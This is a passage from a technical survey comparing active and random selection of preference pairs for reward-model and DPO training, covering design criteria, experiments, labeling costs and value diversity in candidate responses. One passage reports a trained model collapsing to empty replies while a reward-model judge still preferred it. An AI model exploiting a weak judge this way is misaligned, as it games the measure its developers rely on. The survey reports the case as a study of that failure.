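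### What the linear shortcut loses

Dope, ODPO and the practical version of APO all leave out the factor p(1 − p) when they choose pairs, which amounts to assuming that every label is equally noisy. They therefore treat a pair with odds of 99:1 as no less informative than an evenly split pair with the same z. Liu and colleagues object that the resulting designs are not guaranteed to be optimal under the Bradley–Terry model.

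The objection is correct, but a limit on the odds also limits how much efficiency the shortcut can lose. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that feature vectors and θ have length at most 1. Two scores can then differ by at most 2, so the odds cannot exceed 88:12 and p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25. For ordinary pairs, the D-efficiency of the shortcut is at least 0.105/0.25 = 0.42, which means it never needs more than about 2.4 times as many labels as the best design. If the odds can reach 99:1, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 25 times as many labels.

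Liu and colleagues compared the shortcut with a design that includes the full information. The table shows their results when raters are assigned at random. The simulation had five features and 1,000 labels. On PRISM, each reward model chose among two to four responses to a question, and the table gives the average score people had given the chosen responses.

| Choice of pairs | Simulation: error in θ, one pair at a time | Simulation: error in θ, batches of 50 | PRISM: average score, batches of 50 | PRISM: average score, batches of 100 |
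|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1.48 | 1.34 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Linear shortcut | 1.84 | 2.11 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Random | 3.30 | 2.96 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, the shortcut did clearly better than random selection but clearly worse than the full calculation. The omitted factor may not explain the whole gap between the shortcut and the full calculation, because the full calculation also used the consistency of each assigned rater. On PRISM, the shortcut did slightly better than the full calculation, and random selection beat both with the larger batches. One likely reason is that p(1 − p) depends on an estimate of θ, and that estimate is poor with only 1.6 labels per weight.

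Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design, but found it harder to implement and saw no benefit for ordinary pairs. So the shortcut is sensible when most pairs are fairly even or when θ is hard to estimate, but risky when many pairs are lopsided and there are enough labels to identify them.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) makes a similar simplification for questions that are generated rather than picked from an existing set. Its method designs several policies that write prompts for an image generator, so that a user's choice among the resulting images is as informative as possible. To avoid needing θ, the method assumes that each of the K images is equally likely to be chosen. In a test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and chose among four images. After 50 rounds, the learned preferences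 predicted about 60% of its later choices, compared with 25% by guessing.

### Accurate scores or correct winners

D-optimality may be the wrong goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model mainly needs to predict which response wins. For this purpose, whether a confidence interval includes zero matters more than how wide it is.

Suppose the score difference between a correct and an incorrect answer is between 0.5 and 3.5, and the difference between two good summaries is between −0.2 and 0.4. The first interval is five times as wide, so G-optimality favors more labels on the correct and incorrect answers. But the correct answer scores higher at every value in that interval, so only the ranking of the two summaries is still uncertain.

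Zhao and Jun turn this observation into a criterion. A fitted model predicts the right winner for a pair if the error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference |zᵀθ|. The error is roughly proportional to √(zᵀM⁻¹z/T), so the number of labels required is proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z/|zᵀθ|². Their design minimizes this number for the most demanding pair:

minimize maxᵢ √(zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ) / |zᵢᵀθ|.

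This criterion differs from G-optimality in its denominator, which means that a pair half as far from a tie as another needs four times as many labels, other things being equal.

In the three-response example from the previous section, suppose now that A beats B 55% of the time and C loses to each of them about 95% of the time. The G-optimal design still gives about 14% of the labels to the pair AB. Zhao and Jun's criterion gives AB about 98%, since a few labels are enough to show that C is the worst.

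θ is unknown, so they propose two algorithms. One works in rounds, recomputing the design from the latest estimate and dropping pairs whose winner is already clear. At the end, it asks all the questions from these rounds again, because the confidence bound in the proof holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels. This roughly doubles the cost of the rounds.

The other algorithm is greedy and much simpler. It computes a confidence interval for every pair and labels the one with the largest value of

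half the width of the interval − |estimated score difference|.

This value is positive only when the interval includes zero. It is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the two summaries and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the correct and incorrect answers, so the algorithm chooses the summaries.

Zhao and Jun prove that the advantage can be large. In their example, each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and every score difference is 1 except one, which is a small ε. A method that uses only the width of the intervals, as APO does, keeps labeling all d pairs until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy algorithm stops labeling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, before constants and logarithmic factors.

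This goal's weakness is that it gives the most labels to the choices that matter least. In the three-response example, 98% of the budget goes to finding out which of two almost equally good responses is slightly better, even though a language model that produces the worse one loses very little. Scheid and colleagues use regret, which barely increases when a model makes a mistake between near-ties. Zhao and Jun reply that regret depends only on the response chosen as best, so a reward model can have zero regret and still misorder the second- and third-best responses.

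The size of a score difference can also matter. Reinforcement learning penalizes moves away from the original model, so a difference of 3.5 can justify a much larger change than a difference of 0.5, even though the winner is the same. Ranking responses requires only correct winners, but training against the scores also requires differences of a reasonable size. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

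Their main experiment used human labels from Anthropic's dialogue data and fixed features from Gemma 2, and learned only the linear weights. They compared the greedy algorithm with random selection, APO, D-optimality and two other active methods, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Greedy selection led to more accurate predictions of held-out human preferences than all five. D-optimality did well at first but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs closest to a predicted tie, started slowly but nearly caught up. This pattern fits the greedy rule, which combines the width of the interval with the distance from a tie.

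In another test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favored the greedy algorithm over every alternative at all three budgets. The gains over D-optimality were among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

A simulation with 100 pairs shows why distance from a tie is not enough for choosing pairs. Forty of the pairs were close to a tie, and apart from their small score differences, they all varied along the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these pairs and learned little about the other directions, so it left the winners of many easy pairs uncertain and did far worse than every other method. The round-based algorithm settled the most winners after about 10,000 labels and after 20,000.

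## Active selection compared with random selection

When a developer trains a whole language model, or a reward model with several layers, the features of each response change along with the weights. Two responses with very different features before a round of training may have similar ones afterwards, so a design computed in advance goes out of date. The theorems for fixed features no longer apply, and only experiments can show whether active selection still beats random selection.

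Random selection is a strong baseline because it takes almost no effort and its samples roughly match the mix of pairs in the pool. Active selection has to find pairs that are useful enough to justify the effort of searching for them.

### Design criteria for a changing model

Shen and colleagues adapt D-optimality to a neural reward model by using the inputs to its last layer as the features. This is possible because the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those inputs. In each round, the method holds the earlier layers fixed, estimates p for every candidate pair and looks for a batch with a large det M. Once the labels arrive, the developer retrains every layer, which gives new features for the next round. A second version also counts the information from earlier labels.

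Shen and colleagues compared eight methods of selecting response pairs, including random selection, by how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt. The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers, and its inputs were fixed features from language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's dialogue data, and existing reward models supplied the labels. In each round, a method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The two D-optimal methods produced the reward models that ranked responses best, and their results varied less from run to run than those of the other methods. Shen and colleagues reported learning curves but no single figure for the number of labels saved.

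*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to DPO. Its method, ADPO, computes the information matrix for the last layer of the language model and repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the matrix's determinant. If training changes only that layer and the pool is diverse enough, the largest error in the predicted log odds after n labels is at most of order d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. A variant, ADPO+, chooses among pairs that already have labels, so it saves training time but not labeling costs.

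Kveton and colleagues first tested ADPO and ADPO+ on 65,536 pairs of image features with simulated labels. Random selection reached its lowest maximum error with 32,768 pairs, and ADPO+ matched that error with fewer than 8,192. ADPO, which had to choose pairs before seeing their labels, never had a higher maximum error than random selection.

The second test used two language models, Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-3, and 5,000 pairs from Nectar. ADPO+ gave the best fit to the labels, but accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly, showed no clear trend. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many responses were too similar in quality to tell apart. The small pool may also have mattered, because any two selections of 4,096 pairs out of 5,000 share at least 3,192, so no rule could differ much from random selection at that budget.

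*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses weights beyond the last layer. It computes the gradient of each response's implicit score, which shows how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, and uses the difference between two responses' gradients as z. Because a language model has billions of weights, the method computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It then picks the pair with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, leaving out the factor p(1 − p).

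Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers to questions, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round. Models trained on ActiveDPO's pairs generally received higher rewards than those trained on random pairs, though in one setting the methods finished with about the same reward. ActiveDPO also beat APO, but that difference can't be attributed to the choice of pairs alone, because ActiveDPO generated new responses in every round while APO kept the original ones.

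### Choosing the most confident predictions

A different approach is to look for pairs on which the model may be confidently wrong. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combine two rules:

1. Rank prompts by entropy, meaning how unpredictable the model's responses to them are, and keep the highest.
2. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt and select the pairs with the largest difference in implicit score, |r̂₁ − r̂₂|.

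After each batch of 128 labels, they retrain the language model from its starting point on all the labels collected so far.

The second rule seems to contradict the information formula, in which p(1 − p) is smallest for lopsided pairs. Muldrew and colleagues justify it by how DPO learns. The size of a DPO update depends on the probability the model gave to the losing response winning. If the predicted odds are 95:5, this factor is 0.95 when the label contradicts the prediction and 0.05 when it agrees, so a surprising label changes the model a lot. But if predictions at 95:5 are right 95% of the time, the average factor is only 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a predicted tie. The rule therefore makes most sense while the model is overconfident.

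Muldrew and colleagues tested the rules on film reviews with a version of GPT-2 and on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia, both with about 800 million parameters. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the trained models. It compared their outputs with the starting model's on film reviews and with human-written summaries on Reddit posts. The table shows the average share of these comparisons that the trained models won over nine runs.

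| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Overall, the margin rule raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, while entropy alone made little difference. On film reviews, combining the two rules gave a win rate of 0.89 with 512 labels, slightly higher than random selection achieved with 768. The selected batches contained many confident mistakes, as Muldrew and colleagues had hoped.

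This advantage may not last. When Lin and colleagues tried it on Llama-2, the method did well in the first round but later did worse than random selection. They explain that an early reward estimate is often wrong about pairs with large margins, but as the estimate improves, those pairs become easy and labeling them adds little.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar et al., 2026) combines active selection with labels the model produces itself. The model answers each question eight times, and the method treats a response with the most common answer as better than one with the least common answer. If the most common answer is frequent enough, the model usually trains on this pair directly. The labeling budget goes to questions on which the model's answers vary, and to confident answers on questions unlike those it has already answered correctly. The method also generates new questions similar to ones the model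 can solve.

The main comparison used 300 labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5 provided the labels and had access to the correct answers. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama3-8B on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on physics questions from WebInstruct.

| Benchmark | Random selection | CoAct's selection alone | Complete CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.57% | 36.38% | 43.58% |
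| MATH | 12.07% | 11.95% | 14.46% |
| WebInstruct | 9.62% | 13.53% | 15.97% |

Better selection accounted for only about 2 of the 9 points that CoAct gained over random selection on GSM8K, and for none of the gain on MATH. Most of the improvement on these two datasets came from the additional questions and the model's own labels. On WebInstruct, better selection accounted for more than half of the gain.

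### A negative result with newer models

The most direct challenge to active selection is *Random Is Hard to Beat* by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Each of the three tasks used 10,000 examples. The models generated new responses during training, and active and random selection had the same labeling budget.

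Oh and colleagues varied the judge that supplied the labels, using three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version and how the trained model's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each method three times for each combination of task, model and judge.

Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons after random selection and 66% after active selection. On UltraFeedback with GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% after random selection and 49% after active selection, so active selection left it no better than the starting model. One cycle of selection and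 training took about 20.2 times as long with active selection (180.93 seconds) as with random selection (8.95 seconds).

The clearest benefit of active selection was steadier training for Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With Beaver as the judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points after random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.90 across the three runs. A single collapsed run could have produced these figures. After active selection, accuracy rose by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The results with DeBERTa as the judge were similar. But active selection did not prevent large losses in every setting. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with either method. With DeBERTa, active selection rather than random selection led to a large average loss for Llama-3.2-3B.

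Oh and colleagues test a version of Muldrew's method, not D-optimal selection. The method selects high-entropy prompts, then the response pairs with the largest predicted margin. D-optimality gives such pairs less weight and favors pairs whose feature differences are not covered by earlier labels, while the margin rule ignores this coverage. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method and none based on diversity.

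Two studies described above directly compared choosing pairs by margin with choosing them by information. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, D-optimal selection beat the largest-margin rule and other methods. In Kveton and colleagues' image tests, ADPO never had a higher maximum error than the largest-margin rule. The negative result is therefore good evidence against choosing pairs by margin with these models, but it provides little evidence about choosing them by information.

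### Why the results differ

Newly generated responses alone cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Oh and colleagues suggest that pairs from the current model are so relevant to its training that even a random sample works well. But Muldrew and colleagues also generated new responses for every batch, and they found a gain from active selection.

Comparisons that change several things at once can make active selection look more powerful than it is. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched a standard method that used 200,000. Their algorithm chooses responses using several small networks that estimate how uncertain each reward is. But it also updates the language model after every 64 labels and adds a small positive term to keep training stable, whereas the standard method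 takes all its responses from the starting model. The tenfold saving in labels therefore combines several improvements. A fair test of selection alone would compare the algorithm with a version that makes the same frequent updates but chooses pairs at random. The 1,000-fold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million labels is an extrapolation.

The methods also differ in batch diversity. Ranking pairs by margin and taking the top 128 can select several pairs that provide nearly the same information. Shen and colleagues' fast approximation to D-optimality has a milder form of this problem, because it scores each pair against the whole candidate pool rather than against the pairs already in the batch. This may be why their method worked better with smaller batches. ActiveDPO avoids the problem by updating V after every pick, which it can do before the batch is labeled because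 V does not depend on the labels.

Active selection also helps less when the model has little room to improve. Xu and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the best and worst methods differed by 9 points for Llama3-8B, which started at 24% accuracy, but by only 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B, which started at 88%. Room for improvement seems to matter more than the model's general strength. On WebInstruct, where Qwen3-4B started at only 36%, random selection reached 44% and a combination of entropy and margin reached 52%.

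A larger budget can also reduce the advantage of active selection, because a large random sample will include most kinds of useful pairs anyway. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that this advantage narrowed as the number of labeled examples grew. In one setting, random selection reached 90% of the full dataset's performance before any other method, with 1,600 examples. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, so their gains may come from an early stage of training that Oh and colleagues' longer runs had passed.

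The studies also define success differently. D-optimal designs are meant to estimate scores accurately, but a developer may only want a better language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier research suggests that a clear contrast between a good and a bad response is useful for training. The candidate responses came from 30 language models, and a large language model judged them. The resulting data matched or beat data from standard methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. A pair can therefore be a good training example even if its label is easy to predict.

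Win rates can be misleading when the judge is weak, so a selection method can raise the win rate while making the model worse. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B gave shorter and shorter responses until it returned nothing for the 16 prompts they checked. The judge, Beaver, still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

None of the experiments in the table below collected new labels from people.

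| Study | What was trained | Source of labels | Active compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Language models, about 0.8B parameters | GPT-4 | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
| Kveton and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-3 | Existing model rankings in Nectar | Better fit, no clear trend in accuracy |
| Shen and colleagues | Small neural reward models | Larger reward models | Better rankings |
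| Lin and colleagues | Language models, 2B to 7B | Reward models fitted to human labels | Generally higher rewards |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama3-8B, selection alone | GPT-5 with correct answers | Between 0.1 points lower and 3.9 higher |
| Oh and colleagues | Language models, 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

Language-model judges make experiments affordable, but they are more consistent than a group of people. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the same 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. Human raters may split evenly on a near-tie, so a label that looks informative when it comes from a model could be mostly noise when it comes from people. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random selection on human labels, but with fixed features. In related work on classification, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used both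 human and model labels to train classifiers of hate speech on TikTok, and none of its four active selection rules reliably beat random selection.

### When active selection pays

Active selection is worth its cost if

(labels saved) × (price per label) > added computing cost.

The number of labels saved is the number that random selection needs to reach a given quality minus the number that active selection needs to reach it.

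By Oh and colleagues' timings, active selection would add 172 seconds per round, or 4.8 hours in total, to a project that collects 6,400 labels in 100 rounds of 64. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, that is about $19. The TikTok study's human labels were cheap, at $44 for 530, or 8.3 cents each, but comparing two long responses would take more work than classifying a comment. The expert price of $10 is an assumption.

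| Label | Price | Labels that selection must save | Share of the 6,400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap human label | $0.083 | 230 | 3.6% |
| Expert label | $10 | 2 | 0.03% |

Even a twentyfold increase in computing time therefore costs little compared with human labels. The stronger objection to the method that Oh and colleagues tested is that it saved no labels in most settings, so it would not be worth using there however little the computing cost.

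The result changes if the labels come from a model. The TikTok study obtained 25,000 labels from a language model for $29, or about 0.12 cents each. At that price, active selection would have to save about 16,500 labels, more than the whole budget, so the developer should label more pairs at random.

Retraining can cost far more than selection. A developer who selects pairs at random can collect all the labels and train once, while most active methods need an updated model before each new batch. If each update costs $50, 100 rounds add about $5,000 to the $19 selection cost. Active selection would have to save about 500 expert labels, or 8% of the budget, to cover the retraining. With the cheap labels, it could never save enough. Ten rounds of 640 labels would reduce the retraining cost to about $500, but the method would select most pairs using older estimates. Retraining cost is hardly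 a concern for Shen and colleagues' small reward models, which take only a few minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels.

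## Candidate responses and the differences they can reveal

Every method so far chooses comparisons from an existing pool of responses, which determines the design region. In classical paired-comparison experiments, such as those in *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019), the experimenter builds the alternatives from a list of attributes, so every attribute on the list varies. A developer who samples responses from a language model can't be sure which attributes will vary. If the responses never differ in some respect, no pair will reveal what people think about it, whichever criterion is used.

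### A preference that no label can reveal

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a reward model has two features, warmth and religious content, and the sampled responses differ in warmth but are all secular. Every feature difference then has the form z = (a, 0), and the rows of the information matrix M are (m, 0) and (0, 0), where

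m = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ².

The determinant is m × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so M is singular (it has no inverse), and the labels put no limit on the variance of the weight on religious content. Every design in the region has a determinant of zero, so D-optimality cannot rank them. Collecting a thousand times as many labels multiplies m by a thousand but leaves the zeros unchanged.

More diverse raters do not help either when every response in the pool is secular. Suppose a religious rater gives warmth a weight of 1 and religious content a weight of 2, while a secular rater gives them weights of 1 and −2. If two secular responses differ by 1 in warmth, each rater picks the warmer one 73% of the time, so the raters appear to have the same preferences. If the responses instead differed only in religious content, by 1, the religious rater would pick the more religious one 88% of the time and the secular rater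 would pick it 12% of the time.

The usual guarantees for reward models can hold despite this gap. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks at the rate √(d/n) for d features and n labels. They measure the size of the error vector e by √(eᵀΣe), where Σ is the average of zzᵀ in the data. In the example, the weight on religious content could be wrong by 10 and this measure would still be zero.

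Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which choosing the response with the highest estimated score gives a poor result no matter how many labels there are. They address this by lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. This protects users from bad guesses, but it also keeps the model giving secular answers, because nobody has learned who would prefer something else.

Some gaps of this kind are harmless. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) explains that labels cannot identify a feature that adds the same amount to every response's score, such as the prompt's topic, but such a feature never affects which response is better. Religious content is different because the model could have produced responses that differ in it but did not.

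In practice, responses are more likely to differ slightly in religious content than not at all, so the weight on it can be estimated, but only with a very large number of comparisons. Han and colleagues assume that the pool does not consist of near-duplicates, because their guarantees would fail if it did.

### What people preferred and what models offered

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this problem affects real models, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

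The survey covered 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast. Llama-3.3-70B generated four responses to each prompt. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers instructed the model to vary the values, then selected two responses at opposite ends of a dimension and one that was balanced. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

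A person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, with 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for one at the opposite end. Scores varied widely within each country, but the five countries looked similar. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

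Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may score differently. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

The 41% figure excludes choices of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random picking would have given 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually resembled one of the other options, so that two of the four options expressed the same values. When they included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

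The exclusion also leaves little data on each person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an average American who chose the default 61% of the time had only five or six choices left to determine both scores. Scores based on so few choices vary by chance even among people with identical preferences. The survey is good evidence that many people sometimes prefer answers that models rarely give, but it probably overstates how much individuals differ.

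### Asking for different answers

Developers usually generate candidates by sampling the same model several times independently. For the everyday prompts, a set of four such responses included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values.

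Drawing candidate responses from several models may not make them much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses at once and told it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response in a set makes others of the same kind less likely. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

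Four independent GPT-4o responses to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind, so a rater's choice among them mostly reflects wording. In a deliberately varied set, one answer suggested that the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed starting with just five minutes of work, and the fourth said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater's choice among these reveals something about how that person thinks about work.

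Generating a much larger pool might also work. If every model and prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4% per response. A pool would then need 23 independent responses, instead of four, to include a traditional answer 60% of the time, and 19 to match the 53% for survival answers. The true numbers are higher because some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer, so extra samples from them add little. Still, a design criterion could pick out the rare contrasts from a pool of, say, 30 responses.

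Han and colleagues tested a version of this approach with GPT-2-large on film reviews. They generated eight responses for each of 175 prompts and used their criterion to choose one pair per prompt. Training on these pairs produced more positive reviews than training on arbitrary pairs, for the same amount of change to the model.

Their criterion could still overlook a rare kind of answer. It minimizes tr(IΣ⁻¹), where Σ is the average zzᵀ under the design and I measures how much each feature varies among the model's own responses. If the model gives a religious answer 4% of the time, that variance is 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.04, compared with 0.25 if half its answers were religious. The criterion therefore gives little weight to uncertainty about religious content. This weighting makes sense if the trained model should stay close to the original one, but not if the goal is to find out which people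 the original model serves badly.

Candidates can also become less varied over time if each training round uses responses from the latest model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the model can then collapse onto a few responses when the updates are aggressive and most candidates come from the current model. Later comparisons then reveal less and less, however carefully a developer selects them.

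### What a model learned from each pool

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. They took 5,463 training prompts from PRISM and created three pools, each with at most four responses per prompt: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately different responses from Llama-3.3-70B. A GPT-4o judge labeled each pool four times, each time as if it were a person who always favored one end of one of the two dimensions.

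They then adapted Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the same judge compared the adapted models' answers with those of the original models. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model won after supervised training and DPO. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time.

| Value favored by the judge | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Deliberately different, one model |
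|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

This experiment closely resembles the two-feature example. The judge had a clear preference and labeled thousands of prompts, but the model learned little about traditional values from independent samples. When the judge found no difference between responses, its label was arbitrary. The judge's mistakes about what counts as traditional cannot explain the failure, because the same judge did both the labeling and the testing, so the model only had to learn whatever the judge favored.

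Zhang and colleagues write that fine-tuning raised win rates from near chance to around 70–90%, but with deliberately different responses the rates ranged from 55% to 96% across all the fine-tuning methods. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, probably because the original models already favored them. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning worked less well. For survival values, the smaller model won only 43% of comparisons with deliberately different examples and 49% with PRISM's original ones.

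Some of the reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because the researchers often used a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model when they trained on the deliberately different responses. With the other response pools, a weak penalty could make the model refuse to answer. But training on the deliberately different responses still worked better where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, the smaller model won 83% of comparisons after training on deliberately different responses and 51% after training on independent samples from the same model.

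The labels in these experiments came from the judge, not from people. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, the judge matched their labels 86% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values and 78% of the time for survival and self-expression values. Human raters would be less consistent and would also care about accuracy, length and tone. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn these preferences from the more varied pool, but not how many human labels it would need.

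### Which differences should count

Zhang and colleagues chose the two dimensions in advance. An earlier study with about 200 people per country supported the choice, partly by inviting participants to write the answers they would have liked. The researchers say the two dimensions are enough for their negative result, since a dataset that misses such broad differences will probably miss others. They call the positive result "comparatively weaker" because it shows an improvement on only these two dimensions.

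A developer can check a pool before paying for labels by computing the average zzᵀ of its pairs and looking for directions with little variation. But a reward model with thousands of features will have many such directions, and most of them may not matter to anyone. The check also misses any difference that the features do not record. Someone still has to choose what to vary, such as religious content rather than the number of commas. An instruction to show diverse values leaves much of that choice to the language model.

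A simple instruction does not always produce varied responses. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changing the sampling and prompting was not enough to correct the narrow range of book reviews and code that models produced.

### Do contrived contrasts resemble what users see?

Responses written to differ from one another may not resemble the ones a deployed model would give. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether people's choices between such responses predict their choices between ordinary ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score, these choices would be predictive because the same weights θ apply to every pair. But if preferences are not linear, someone who chooses a secular answer over a sermon might still welcome a brief mention of faith.

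Making responses deliberately different can also introduce verbal habits. When the smaller Llama model received ten secular-rational examples from the varied pool and a question about organic food, its answer opened "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later included "As a critical thinker". It used neither phrase when given examples from the other two pools. A judge looking for secular-rational values may reward an answer for announcing them as well as for reasoning by them, so some of the measured gains could come from such phrases.

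Zhang and colleagues took some precautions when they used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. They told the model to leave out openings such as "As a X". Raters wrote many of the prompts themselves, and the first set of responses in each conversation included one default answer and three deliberately different ones. The raters' prompts and the default answers connect the comparisons to ordinary use. However, no set contains two default answers, so the dataset can't be used to test how well the learned preferences predict choices between default answers.

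Another option is to use contrasting responses that people have already written. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) built sets of answers from Reddit comments. They removed near-duplicates and grouped comments that differed in wording, emotional tone and popularity. These answers express views that real people held, but Reddit comments are not much like a chatbot's replies, and the researchers still had to choose which differences to look for.

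When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, adding unusual responses can change how a model ranks the usual ones. Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that favors responses with a higher average chance of beating the sampled candidates. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to a contrived response C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. These rates do not fit Bradley–Terry, which would require A to beat C more often than B does, since A beats B more than half the time. If developers sample only A and B, equally often, A averages 52.5% and B averages 47.5%, counting a response against itself as 50%. If they sample all three equally, A averages 53% and B averages 63%, so training favors B although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

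A developer has the most reason to use contrived contrasts when it intends to change what users see. If training succeeds, a grieving user who wants a religious answer will get one, and the contrast will no longer be artificial for that person. A developer who only wants to refine the model's usual answers has less reason to pay for labels on responses the model would almost never give.

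## Raters as instruments of unequal consistency

The designer can also choose which rater judges each comparison. If all raters are trying to judge the same true score, they are like measuring instruments that differ in precision.

### One true score, different amounts of noise

In the simplest model, introduced earlier, all raters share the same weights θ and differ only in consistency β. A rater prefers the first response with probability p = σ(βθᵀz), and one label provides information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ about θ.

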